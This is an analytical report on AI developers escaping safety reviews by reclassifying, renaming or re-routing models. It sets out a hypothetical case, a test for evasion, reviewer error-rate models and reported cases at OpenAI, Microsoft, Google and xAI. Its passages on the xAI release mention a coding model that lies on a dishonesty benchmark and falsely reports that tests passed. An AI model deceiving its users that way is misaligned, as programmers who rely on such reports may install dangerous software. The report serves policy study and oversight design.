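# Preventing AI developers from evading safety review by changing the approval channel

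## What does it mean to evade a safety review by changing the approval channel?

In many industries, companies need official permission to sell a product, and most of these industries have more than one way to get it. A new drug goes through years of trials, while a small change to an existing one may need little more than a notice to the agency. AI is developing a similar structure. The companies that build the most capable models run their own safety reviews before release, and lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have added legal requirements that vary in strictness. When one review is easier than another, a developer has a reason to prefer it. The developer can sometimes get the easier review by changing how it describes, packages or submits a system, without breaking any rules or changing the system much.

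Tax lawyers call it avoidance when a taxpayer stays within the law and evasion when the taxpayer breaks it. Changing the approval channel to escape a safety review falls somewhere between the two. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of the EU's AI Act, calls this "avoision" and limits the term to behaviour that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and pays better than compliance. By the estimates it cites, making a system comply with the Act can cost as much as €400,000, while fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a firm can save money by escaping the rules but has a strong reason not to break them openly. A definition of evading a safety review has to include this lawful kind, because it would otherwise miss most of the problem.

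### Testing tied to a power to refuse

The strictest form of review is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regulator requiring a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and using the test data to decide whether to allow that step. The model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers report certain test results to the government but did not give it the power to block further steps based on them, so it was not approval regulation.

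The two powers also strengthen each other. A regulator can insist on how a firm runs its tests because it needs the results to make its decision. The firm tests more than it otherwise would because it faces a higher bar than it would set for itself. That pressure drops once the regulator grants approval. Makers of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further study five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. They also say the regime's main cost is the experiments that come before the decision. This presumably makes an easier review attractive, since a developer who reaches one avoids the testing as well as the risk of refusal.

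Approval regulation depends on conditions that drugs meet. The regulator can tell which firms are developing products, can see that they are testing them, and has established ways of measuring harm. Most importantly, it knows that the product it is regulating is a molecule. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI offers anything as stable. Developers and their customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower data) or surround it with software that gives it tools, and either change can alter the risk. There is no settled answer to when the result becomes a new product that has to go back to the regulator. In one failure they describe, the regulator decides with full information about the original model but never sees the modified one.

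They conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they do not call it impossible. The largest obstacles they name are weak enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Even US drug law began, in 1906, without a veto over ordinary drugs.

Little of what governments now do or propose for AI fits the full definition, and for now the power to block a release rests mostly with the companies. When the White House considered vetting models in May 2026, the reported plan would not necessarily have let officials block one. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would require testing, but *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could stop a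 model only by asking a federal judge. It could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government authority to halt dangerous deployments.

### Stages, gates and triggers

A gate is a point where work must stop until a reviewer approves it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider separate gates on training a model, on giving access to it through the developer's servers, and on publishing its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Aviation and nuclear power already use staged approval. A reactor operator, for example, needs one permit to build the reactor and another licence to run it.

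Internal use, in which only the organisation that built the system can use it, comes after training and before any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a form of deployment. Internal use carries risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff often work with versions that will comply with any request, and how a company may let such a system change its code or launch training runs. After that, a developer may give access to selected customers, then to the public. Publishing the weights is a further step, and it is hard to undo because anyone can keep a copy.

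A safety review at public release comes too late for some dangers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the AI evaluation group METR, lists theft of the weights, misuse by employees, and models that pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Withdrawing a public service stops outsiders from misusing it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company holds them.

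An approval channel is a defined route to permission, with its own entry conditions, evidence, reviewer and power to refuse. It may contain one gate or several in sequence. A review becomes compulsory when its trigger is met. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes two kinds of trigger: the capability thresholds in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the amount of computation used in training, which the EU sets at 10^25 operations for models it presumes to carry systemic risk. A trigger can also be an event. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models, a developer must publish a transparency report before it "deploys" a new model. Kwon and Casper read "deploys" as making the model available to a third party. How a developer can avoid review depends on the kind of trigger. It can stay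 just under a numerical threshold, or refrain from the act that the law names.

Somebody has to decide which approval channel a system belongs in before any reviewer has looked at its safety, so this classification decision rests largely on how the system is described. Often the developer makes it alone (self-classification). Even a careful developer may find the categories hard to apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines one such boundary, between a "model" and the "system" built around it, and warns that the ambiguity puts duties on the wrong parties and leaves gaps in enforcement.

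### The routes around a refusal

An invented case makes the options concrete. Suppose that a company called Marlow has trained a model called Tern, in a country where a regulator must approve every new general-purpose model above a set level of capability before public release. Tests show that Tern can find unknown flaws in well-defended networks and break in through them with little human help. The regulator refuses. (Real events have come close. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out this level of ability in its model Astra and paused work that fell short of its stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It released the model the next month, with a warning about its skill at hacking, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.)

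Marlow could fix Tern and apply again, which is the purpose of the refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "release gate regulation", in which a regulator unconvinced by the tests could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards, or further training on different data. All of that is slow, and Marlow has already paid for the training, so its lawyers search the rules for another way to get approval.

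They realize that updates require only a notice. Marlow could release Tern as the next version of Wren, an older model that is already approved. It could also move Wren towards Tern's abilities more slowly, through small updates that each look unimportant.

Or Marlow could give Tern a less alarming purpose by selling it as a tool for firms to check their own software for bugs. Tern would then go through a channel for office products, whose reviewer asks about reliability but not about attacks. The model would still find flaws in anybody's software. Yew and colleagues describe a similar tactic at Chrysler, which designed a small 2001 vehicle so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck, imported it as a passenger car to escape a tax on trucks, and then took out the rear seats to make it a truck again.

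Some forms of release may need no approval. If the country exempts research, Marlow can hand Tern to "research partners", and if it exempts open-source software, Marlow can publish the weights. Publishing the weights after a refusal would be perverse, because it is the least reversible form of release. Not every law allows this. The EU's partial exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk.

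Marlow might also split the project between two models, one that finds the flaws and one that writes the attacks. Each stays below the capability level, and the customer combines them. Or Marlow might train smaller models to imitate Tern, a technique called distillation, so that each falls under a computation threshold.

Lastly, Marlow can leave Tern and its description unchanged and look for another reviewer: a different country's authority, a different testing firm, or a new panel at the same agency next spring. Each new reviewer adds another chance of mistaken approval. This route fits poorly into the taxonomy of Yew and colleagues, who sort evasive moves by whether they escape a law's scope, exploit its exemptions or land in one of its lighter categories. Those moves all concern classification and can be made before any reviewer has refused approval, whereas a developer shops for another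 reviewer only after it has been refused or fears it will be.

### A test for evasion

Channel-switching means moving substantially the same system from one approval channel to another, and it is not wrong in itself. Under a workable test, it is evasion when all three conditions hold: the system and its risk are substantially the same, the new review is weaker, and no safety reason explains the move.

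Finance and tax law have similar ideas. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes regulatory arbitrage as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014) explains that courts try to separate transactions with a real business purpose from those that a company carries out largely for the tax result. For AI, comparing the two reviews is more practical than asking whether a move defeats the purpose of a law, because anyone with both files can make the comparison, whereas people can argue for years about the purpose of a new law.

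Whether a system counts as "the same" should depend on the ability that led to the refusal. Tern is therefore still the same system if it is only renamed, but not if its attack skills have been trained out and tests prove it. A review is weaker if it requires less evidence, uses a less independent reviewer or lacks the power to refuse. Being cheaper and faster cannot count as a safety reason for choosing a review, because weaker reviews nearly always are, so developers could nearly always use that excuse.

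Now suppose Marlow keeps Tern from the public and applies to a lighter channel for limited access, so that hospitals and power companies can use it to search their own networks for flaws. Marlow knows who each customer is, logs what they do and can cut them off. This is a legitimate choice of channel, because the risk is no longer the one the regulator refused. But if anybody with an email address can become a "selected customer", that risk returns and Marlow is evading the review.

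Honest misclassification is a harder case for the test. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, though no single change seemed to matter. A developer might file such a system as an update in good faith. The test would still come out positive, because the system is the same whichever form the developer files, the review for updates is weaker, and no safety reason explains the choice. That is a serious defect if a positive result means a fine, but much less serious if it means that the system goes back for the full review.

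Sometimes the government changes the channel. In June 2026 US export controls, a body of law with other purposes, cut off access to two Anthropic models for 19 days, as The News International reported. That move made things stricter, so the test has nothing to say against it. A regulator could equally decide that models like Tern need only a notice from now on. The public would lose as much protection as if Marlow had found a loophole, but Marlow would have evaded nothing, and the remedy would lie with whoever oversees the regulator. (It would be different if Marlow had obtained the change by misdescribing Tern.)

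If Marlow releases Tern without seeking any approval, it breaks the rule outright, without using a second channel or arguing that Tern belongs in a different category. This kind of violation can be very hard to detect when a system is used only inside the company. Channel-switching tends to leave a paper trail because the developer has to claim that some other rule applies.

### Intent or effect

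The remaining question is whether the developer's intent should matter, and tax law offers support for both answers. *Gregory v. Helvering*, a US Supreme Court case, is the accepted source of the idea that a transaction may need a business purpose beyond saving tax. Yet *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) interprets the same opinion to mean that a taxpayer's motive is generally irrelevant to whether they keep the tax benefit. Partnoy would give motive more weight, suggesting that scholars judging regulatory arbitrage should ask whether the people involved reasonably believed they deserved the lighter treatment.

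The effect of a change in approval channel, rather than the developer's intent, should decide which safety review applies. A model that can break into a power company is equally dangerous whether its developer avoided review by mistake or on purpose, and a regulator who had to prove bad faith before ordering a test would often be too late. Bad faith would also be hard to prove, since most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. Requiring a safety reason for the change doesn't make the decision depend on intent, because a reviewer can judge the reason from the record of what the developer changed, what it tested, and who now has access.

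Intent should affect the penalty. A developer that misfiled an update by mistake and sends it for full review on learning of the error has done roughly what it should, and punishing it would discourage others from checking for their own errors. A developer that knew the filing was wrong, or that refuses to send the update for full review, should be treated more harshly. Marlow would struggle to claim an honest mistake, because it has a letter from the regulator explaining exactly what is wrong with Tern.

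## How much protection is lost when an easier route exists?

Economists can use reviewers' error rates to make a simple estimate of how much protection a switch to an easier approval route can remove. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising decisions when every reviewer sometimes accepts a bad project or rejects a good one. In a hierarchy, every reviewer has to approve a project before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another.

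The theory was meant to compare bureaucracies with markets, but it also fits safety review well. Review gates in sequence form a hierarchy, while separate approval channels become a polyarchy once a developer can take a system refused by one channel to another.

### Two gates and a way round them

Suppose one reviewer passes a share *a* of a given kind of system, another passes a share *b*, and their mistakes are independent. A hierarchy then passes *a* × *b*. A polyarchy passes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), because it rejects a system only if both reviewers do.

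Suppose two hypothetical gates each independently pass 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. If a system must pass both, 1% of unsafe systems and 81% of safe ones get through. If passing either gate is enough, 19% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones get through. Requiring both gates therefore stops more unsafe systems, but it also stops more safe ones.

In this example both gates are still compulsory, but a system that fails either one can try a lenient third route, which passes 50% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones. The gates pass 1% of unsafe systems and the lenient route passes half of the other 99%, so 50.5% of unsafe systems are approved, along with about 99% of safe ones.

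If developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, the gates alone approve 1 unsafe system and 729 safe ones, so about 0.14% of approved systems are unsafe. Opening the lenient route raises those numbers to about 50 unsafe systems and 891 safe ones. The unsafe share is then about 5.4%, nearly forty times higher.

| Arrangement | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems passed | Unsafe share of approvals |
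|---|---|---|---|
| One strict gate | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Two strict gates, both required | 1% | 81% | 0.14% |
| Two strict gates, either enough | 19% | 99% | 2.1% |
| Both required, then the lenient route | 50.5% | 99% | 5.4% |
| Lenient route only | 50% | 95% | 5.5% |

The last two rows are almost the same. Once refused systems can use the lenient route, the strict gates stop no unsafe systems that the lenient reviewer would have let through. The number of unsafe systems that reach the public is slightly higher than if the country abolished the gates and sent everything to the lenient reviewer. The pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because a system that can try several channels always has at least as good a chance of approval as it would have at the easiest one alone.

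If one approval is enough, a large group of strict reviewers can be as lenient as a single lenient reviewer. An unsafe system with a 10% chance of approval from each of seven independent reviewers has a 52% chance of getting at least one approval. In a polyarchy, where any one reviewer can accept a project, the chance of accepting any project, good or bad, approaches certainty as the number of reviewers grows (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*).

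### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is often unrealistic. Two testing firms that run the same published tests will tend to miss the same dangers. If their mistakes coincide completely, the share of unsafe systems that pass stays at 10% when a second, equally strict gate is added, whether developers must clear both gates or only one. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.5, 5.5% of unsafe systems pass when developers must clear both gates, and 14.5% pass when clearing either one is enough.

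Overlap between reviewers' mistakes protects much less when one reviewer is lenient. If the lenient reviewer passes everything the strict gates would pass and more, the combined arrangement still lets through 50% of unsafe systems. A developer who expects similar reviewers to agree therefore has a reason to look for a more lenient one.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model sellers who can turn to an easier certifier after a stricter one refuses them. The sellers don't know how good their products are, and certifiers with the same standard always reach the same verdict. Sellers may try the stricter certifier first because it keeps refusals secret. Academic authors similarly submit to a less selective journal after a leading one rejects their paper.

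Buyers in the model understand what sellers are doing, so approval from the easier certifier carries a stigma. Suppose that half of all acceptable products are of high quality, that half the sellers try the demanding certifier first, and that buyers cannot see earlier refusals. Under the formula in the 2008 version of *Fear of Rejection?* by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, the easier approval should lower buyers' estimate of the chance that a product is of high quality from one in two to one in three. Making refusals public in this model benefits sellers as a group but leaves buyers less informed about quality, because fewer sellers risk applying to the demanding certifier.

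Stigma would be justified in the example with the lenient third route, where about 23% of the systems that the reviewer approves after a refusal are unsafe. But customers can react only if they know which channel approved a system, and many of the people at risk from an unsafe model aren't its customers.

### Developers who know more, and who start with the easiest route

If reviewers' mistakes are independent and developers can keep trying after a refusal, the order in which they try the channels does not change how many unsafe systems get through. But less strict review takes place when every developer starts with the lenient route, because that reviewer approves 905 of the 1,000 systems and only the other 95 reach the strict gates.

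Carpenter and Ezell argue that a demanding review pressures developers to test their systems, and the developers of those 905 systems escape that pressure. With less testing, they would find and fix fewer dangers, and more than 10% of submissions might be unsafe. Sah and Stiglitz likewise warn that the chance of acceptance affects which projects people choose to develop. If 20% of submissions were unsafe, the unsafe share of approvals with the lenient route open would rise from 5.4% to about 11%.

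A developer can choose a channel more effectively when it has private knowledge of its system's dangers. Suppose one channel tests only for help with cyberattacks and another only for help with biological weapons. Half of the unsafe systems have one danger and half have the other, and each channel catches every system with the danger it tests for. A developer that picks a channel at random gets an unsafe system approved half the time. One that has seen its own test results can pick the channel that doesn't test for its system's danger and get approved on the first attempt every time.

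An average pass rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome for a developer that knows what is wrong with its system. Even if the reviewer of office products in Marlow's case caught half of all unsafe systems, Tern would still pass.

### When sellers prefer a tougher reviewer

Some sellers have good reasons to avoid the easiest reviewer. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies a firm that needs to persuade users to adopt its technology. The firm chooses among certifiers that differ in how much weight they give its interests relative to the users'. A tougher certifier is more likely to refuse, but its endorsement makes users more willing to adopt the technology or pay for it.

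*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) expresses the core of this model as a user's benefit of *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the technology's known strength, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is the value of any concessions, such as free licences. Only the certifier learns *b*, and users adopt an endorsed technology if they expect the total to be at least zero. The owner of a strong technology can therefore use a friendly certifier and concede little, while the owner of a weak one has to concede more and choose a certifier that users find more credible.

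To test the model, Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. As predicted, the bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions, and the pattern was stronger in fields with many rival bodies. This is decent evidence that the choice of certifier shapes the rules, though it doesn't show whether the approved standards were good.

Lerner and Tirole's model is also a reason for caution about regulation. They find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive technologies, and that partial regulation of attractive ones makes society worse off. But these results depend on users being able to reject an endorsement they don't trust and receiving the benefit or harm themselves. In the model, the firm also knows no more about the hidden quality than users do.

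Safety review usually lacks those conditions. A legal permission is equally valid whichever channel grants it, and most victims of an attack using Tern would be people who never chose to use it. A hospital might still pay more for a model that had passed the stricter review, which would give some developers a reason to seek that review. But a developer that mainly needs permission to release its model would have little reason to risk being refused by the stricter channel.

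Shopping among reviewers can also mislead people even when every reviewer is honest and equally strict. In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model of credit ratings, each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the seller can choose which ratings to publish, so the published ratings are too high on average. Investors in the model don't allow for this selection, so the ratings mislead them.

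If two agencies are each equally likely to rate an asset one point too high or one point too low, independently of each other, the higher rating is too high three times in four and averages half a point above the truth. If the errors double to two points, the average exaggeration doubles to one point. Skreta and Veldkamp use a similar mechanism to explain why ratings became inflated in the years before 2009. Sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but assets had become more complex, so agencies made larger errors in their ratings and sellers gained more by shopping for the highest one.

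The same could happen with AI if a developer commissioned several evaluations of a model and submitted only the most favourable one. Developers would gain most from doing this where dangerous abilities are hardest to measure.

### When a second route is worth having

The strict gates in the example block 171 of the 900 safe systems, and the public loses whatever good those systems would have done. One of them might have helped hospitals find flaws in their networks before attackers did. A developer with no alternative also has to put up with a reviewer who is slow or wrong, whereas a rival gives the existing reviewer a reason to improve.

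Sequenced review causes delay. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, find that a hierarchy has the largest losses from delay of the three arrangements when those losses grow with the length of the sequence. They also show that a committee in which every member must agree has the same acceptance rule as a hierarchy, but its members can work at the same time. This takes more of the reviewers' time in total, because they all examine even the systems that the first gate would have stopped, but the review finishes sooner and keeps both vetoes. Competition could also make reviewers faster by making them less thorough.

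Reviewers may respond to shopping by becoming stricter. In the 1985 discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers set their own standards. A reviewer in a polyarchy knows that other reviewers have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it sets a higher bar than a reviewer in a hierarchy. In one worked case, with equal gains and losses and evenly spread errors, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy when most projects are bad, whereas a worse mix of projects counted against the polyarchy when pass rates were fixed.

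The lenient reviewer in the example has a similar reason to become stricter, since about 37% of the systems the gates refuse are unsafe, compared with 10% of all submissions. But the reviewers in that model are firms that bear the losses from their own bad choices. A testing firm has little reason to raise its standards if it loses customers when it refuses systems and pays nothing when a system it approved causes harm.

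Whether a second route does more good than harm depends on how the value of a safe approval compares with the damage from an unsafe one. Sah and Stiglitz imagine that both reviewers examine every project. The choice between a hierarchy, where both must approve, and a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, then matters only when the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy is better if the projects they disagree on are worth accepting on average.

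To put this as a formula, let *G* be the gain from approving a safe system and *L* the loss from approving an unsafe one. Let *s* be the share of submissions that are safe and *u* the share that are unsafe, and let *p* and *q* be each reviewer's pass rates for safe and unsafe systems. Accepting either approval is better than requiring both when

*s* × *G* × *p*(1 − *p*) > *u* × *L* × *q*(1 − *q*).

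With the two strict gates, *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are both 0.09, so they cancel out. Since safe submissions outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one, accepting either approval is better if an unsafe approval does less than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good.

The lenient third route is a worse trade-off. Compared with requiring both gates and allowing no second chance, it approves about 162 more safe systems and about 50 more unsafe ones. It is worth having only if approving an unsafe system does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. That might be true of an office assistant whose worst fault is a wrong total in a spreadsheet, but it is very unlikely to be true of a model that could disable a power company.

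The loss from a wrong refusal also tends to be less than the full value of the system. The developer can return with better evidence, so the loss is mostly delay. The harm from a wrong approval can be permanent if the developer publishes the weights, so the lenient route should have to meet an even stricter test for open-weight models.

The case for a second chance is much stronger when the second review is as demanding as the first. Suppose a refused system can try again by passing two new gates, whose reviewers make mistakes independently of the first pair. About 2% of unsafe systems and 96% of safe ones then get through, which is better on both counts than a single strict gate. Compared with no second chance, this approves about 139 more safe systems for each additional unsafe one, so it is worthwhile even when an unsafe approval does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Much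 of that benefit disappears if the new reviewers use the same tests as the first pair, because they wrongly refuse many of the same safe systems.

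## Have AI companies moved models around their own safety reviews?

Several AI companies have released models without a review, safeguard or report that their own rules seemed to require. They usually argued that the rule did not apply, for instance because the model was experimental or built only for coding, and seldom described the release as an exception.

The evidence varies in quality. Much of the evidence about events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 is sworn testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company. Musk has a rival AI company and could gain from hindering OpenAI, as Khaleej Times noted in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The main account of several releases in 2025 and 2026 comes from critics. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety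 commitments* presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep to their safety policies. It includes the companies' replies, but a critic chose and interpreted them.

### A claimed exemption at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models, under a process that dated from 2021. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a policy paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. When a model reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on, the board reviewed it before its first release or its use in a further product. Staff prepared a file on the model's risks for the board, including the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft also ran its own later review of each product built on a model, so a model in a Microsoft product had to pass two reviews. The paper's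 description of the board doesn't include the thresholds or who could waive a review.

In a video deposition heard at Musk's trial in May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

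The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. The partial *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, covers a 52-page memo that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to its independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. One section accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the safety board, and OpenAI's lawyer linked that section to GPT-4 Turbo in her questions.

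Sutskever's testimony does not independently support Murati's. He said he got the information and the screenshots from her, believed her, and never spoke to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. The sworn evidence therefore rests on Murati's account, and she had firsthand knowledge of both conversations. It does not establish whether Altman made up the exemption or presented a hedged answer from Kwon as a firm one. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

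OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that Musk's lawyer cited Murati's testimony when he questioned Altman about his honesty, and that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief objecting to the questioning. Neither OpenAI's argument nor the lawyers' objection addresses what Altman told Murati about the legal department.

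This was not evasion, because the model got its review. The test for evasion requires that substantially the same system get a weaker review with no safety reason for the change. But it came close to evasion, because Murati had only Altman's word for what the lawyers had decided. If she had not checked, the model might have skipped the board.

There may also have been a fair argument for an exemption, because GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, which the board had already reviewed. Without knowing the thresholds, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it needed its own review. A legal department can interpret such a rule, but its interpretation isn't evidence that the model is safe.

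### Misreported approvals and a test in India

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports this in its summary of an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders' accounts.

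It's unclear from the summary whether OpenAI released the other two. If it did, it broke the rule, and if not, the directors still had false information about a review they were supposed to oversee. Neither case would be channel-switching, since nobody claimed that a different rule applied. But a false report of approval can prevent a review just as effectively as an exemption, because the people who might have insisted on one think it has already happened.

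The evidence for the test in India is stronger. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation that dates the test to 2022. By that account, users did not know they were trying GPT-4, and OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the test used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed it.

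Microsoft could have argued that a limited test is not a release. Trying a model on a few users first can be a real safety measure, and Microsoft's 2023 paper lists an incremental release among the ways it managed the risks of Bing Chat. But the same paper describes the joint review as coming before a model's first release, and the people in India were ordinary members of the public. (The paper is later than the test, so the rule may have been looser in 2022.)

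These accounts don't show whether Microsoft classed the test as something less than a release or simply went ahead. If it classed the test that way, the case meets the criteria for evasion, because the model was the same, it skipped the joint board's review, and none of the accounts gives a safety reason for skipping the review. If Microsoft simply went ahead, it broke the rule without using another channel.

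Campbell said the model did not pose a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable safety processes as its models became more powerful. TechCrunch describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. According to Hagey, Altman hadn't told the directors about it. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they were getting.

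### Two releases without a safety report

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a major model that describes its abilities, safety tests and known risks. Nobody outside the company has to approve the card, but it is often the only way for outsiders to find out whether the company carried out its own review.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published the model card some weeks later. Google said that it had already done safety testing and that a card would come when the model was generally available. In September 2025, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were concerned Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public commitments through a "novel way to release new models", a complaint that fits the Gemini release.

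This case meets the test for evasion as far as publication is concerned. The "experimental" label would be a safety reason if it meant that access was limited to a small group of users whom Google could monitor and cut off, but members of the public could use the model. The late model card does not show that Google skipped or weakened the tests themselves.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 and said it needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. This may have been reasonable, since a model clearly weaker than one already reviewed probably adds little danger, and OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass its reasoning model o3. But o3 was still unreleased when GPT-4.1 launched, so the public had no report on the stronger model either.

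The GPT-4.1 case is mostly an example of an unclear rule. "Frontier" can mean the most capable model a company has, the most capable on the market, or any model above some fixed level, and OpenAI did not say in its answer which it meant. A company that can choose among those meanings after training a model can nearly always find one that exempts the model.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had a much clearer rule. The risk framework it published in August 2025 used MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will state things that contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. As Gallagher describes the framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

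xAI's justification was that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this. People ask a general chatbot about medicine or politics, where a lie can do harm that a coding tool would rarely have the chance to do. But a coding model also has to tell its user what it changed and whether the tests passed, and a programmer who believes a false report may install dangerous software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with models that act on their own over many steps, as coding models often do.

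By Gallagher's account, this is the clearest case of evasion among these releases. The coding label removed the limit altogether without changing the model or its score. A different limit for coding models might be defensible, but xAI would have needed to set one and give evidence for it before the release. Instead, the exemption appeared a week after the rule. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just within the limit.

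### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing measurement

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is about which safeguards its risk rating required. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

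Near the start of its safety report for the model, OpenAI says it is activating the associated safeguards. Gallagher notes that OpenAI later acknowledges in the report that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could work by itself on long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

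On the critics' reading, the safeguards apply to any model with a High rating for cybersecurity. On OpenAI's, they apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. If OpenAI treats an unmeasured ability as absent, the safeguards won't apply under its reading until somebody invents a better test, however good the model is at hacking. If it treats the ability as present, the two readings lead to the same result.

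OpenAI's reading could have a safety reason, because a model that cannot work alone for long is probably less dangerous. To rely on that reason here, OpenAI would need evidence that this model has that limit. Without that evidence, the case meets the test for evasion when judged by its effect, because the same model gets weaker protection. OpenAI may still have acted in good faith, since companies sometimes write unclear rules by accident and OpenAI disclosed in its own report that the safeguards might seem to fall short.

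The Midas Project also alleges that the release breached California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Under that law, the meaning of a company's own policy is a legal question, but no independent body could settle it before the model went on sale.

### A new version on an old evaluation

Google faced a similar complaint the same month over an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses more computation on difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

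When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days. The timing supports this inference but doesn't prove it.

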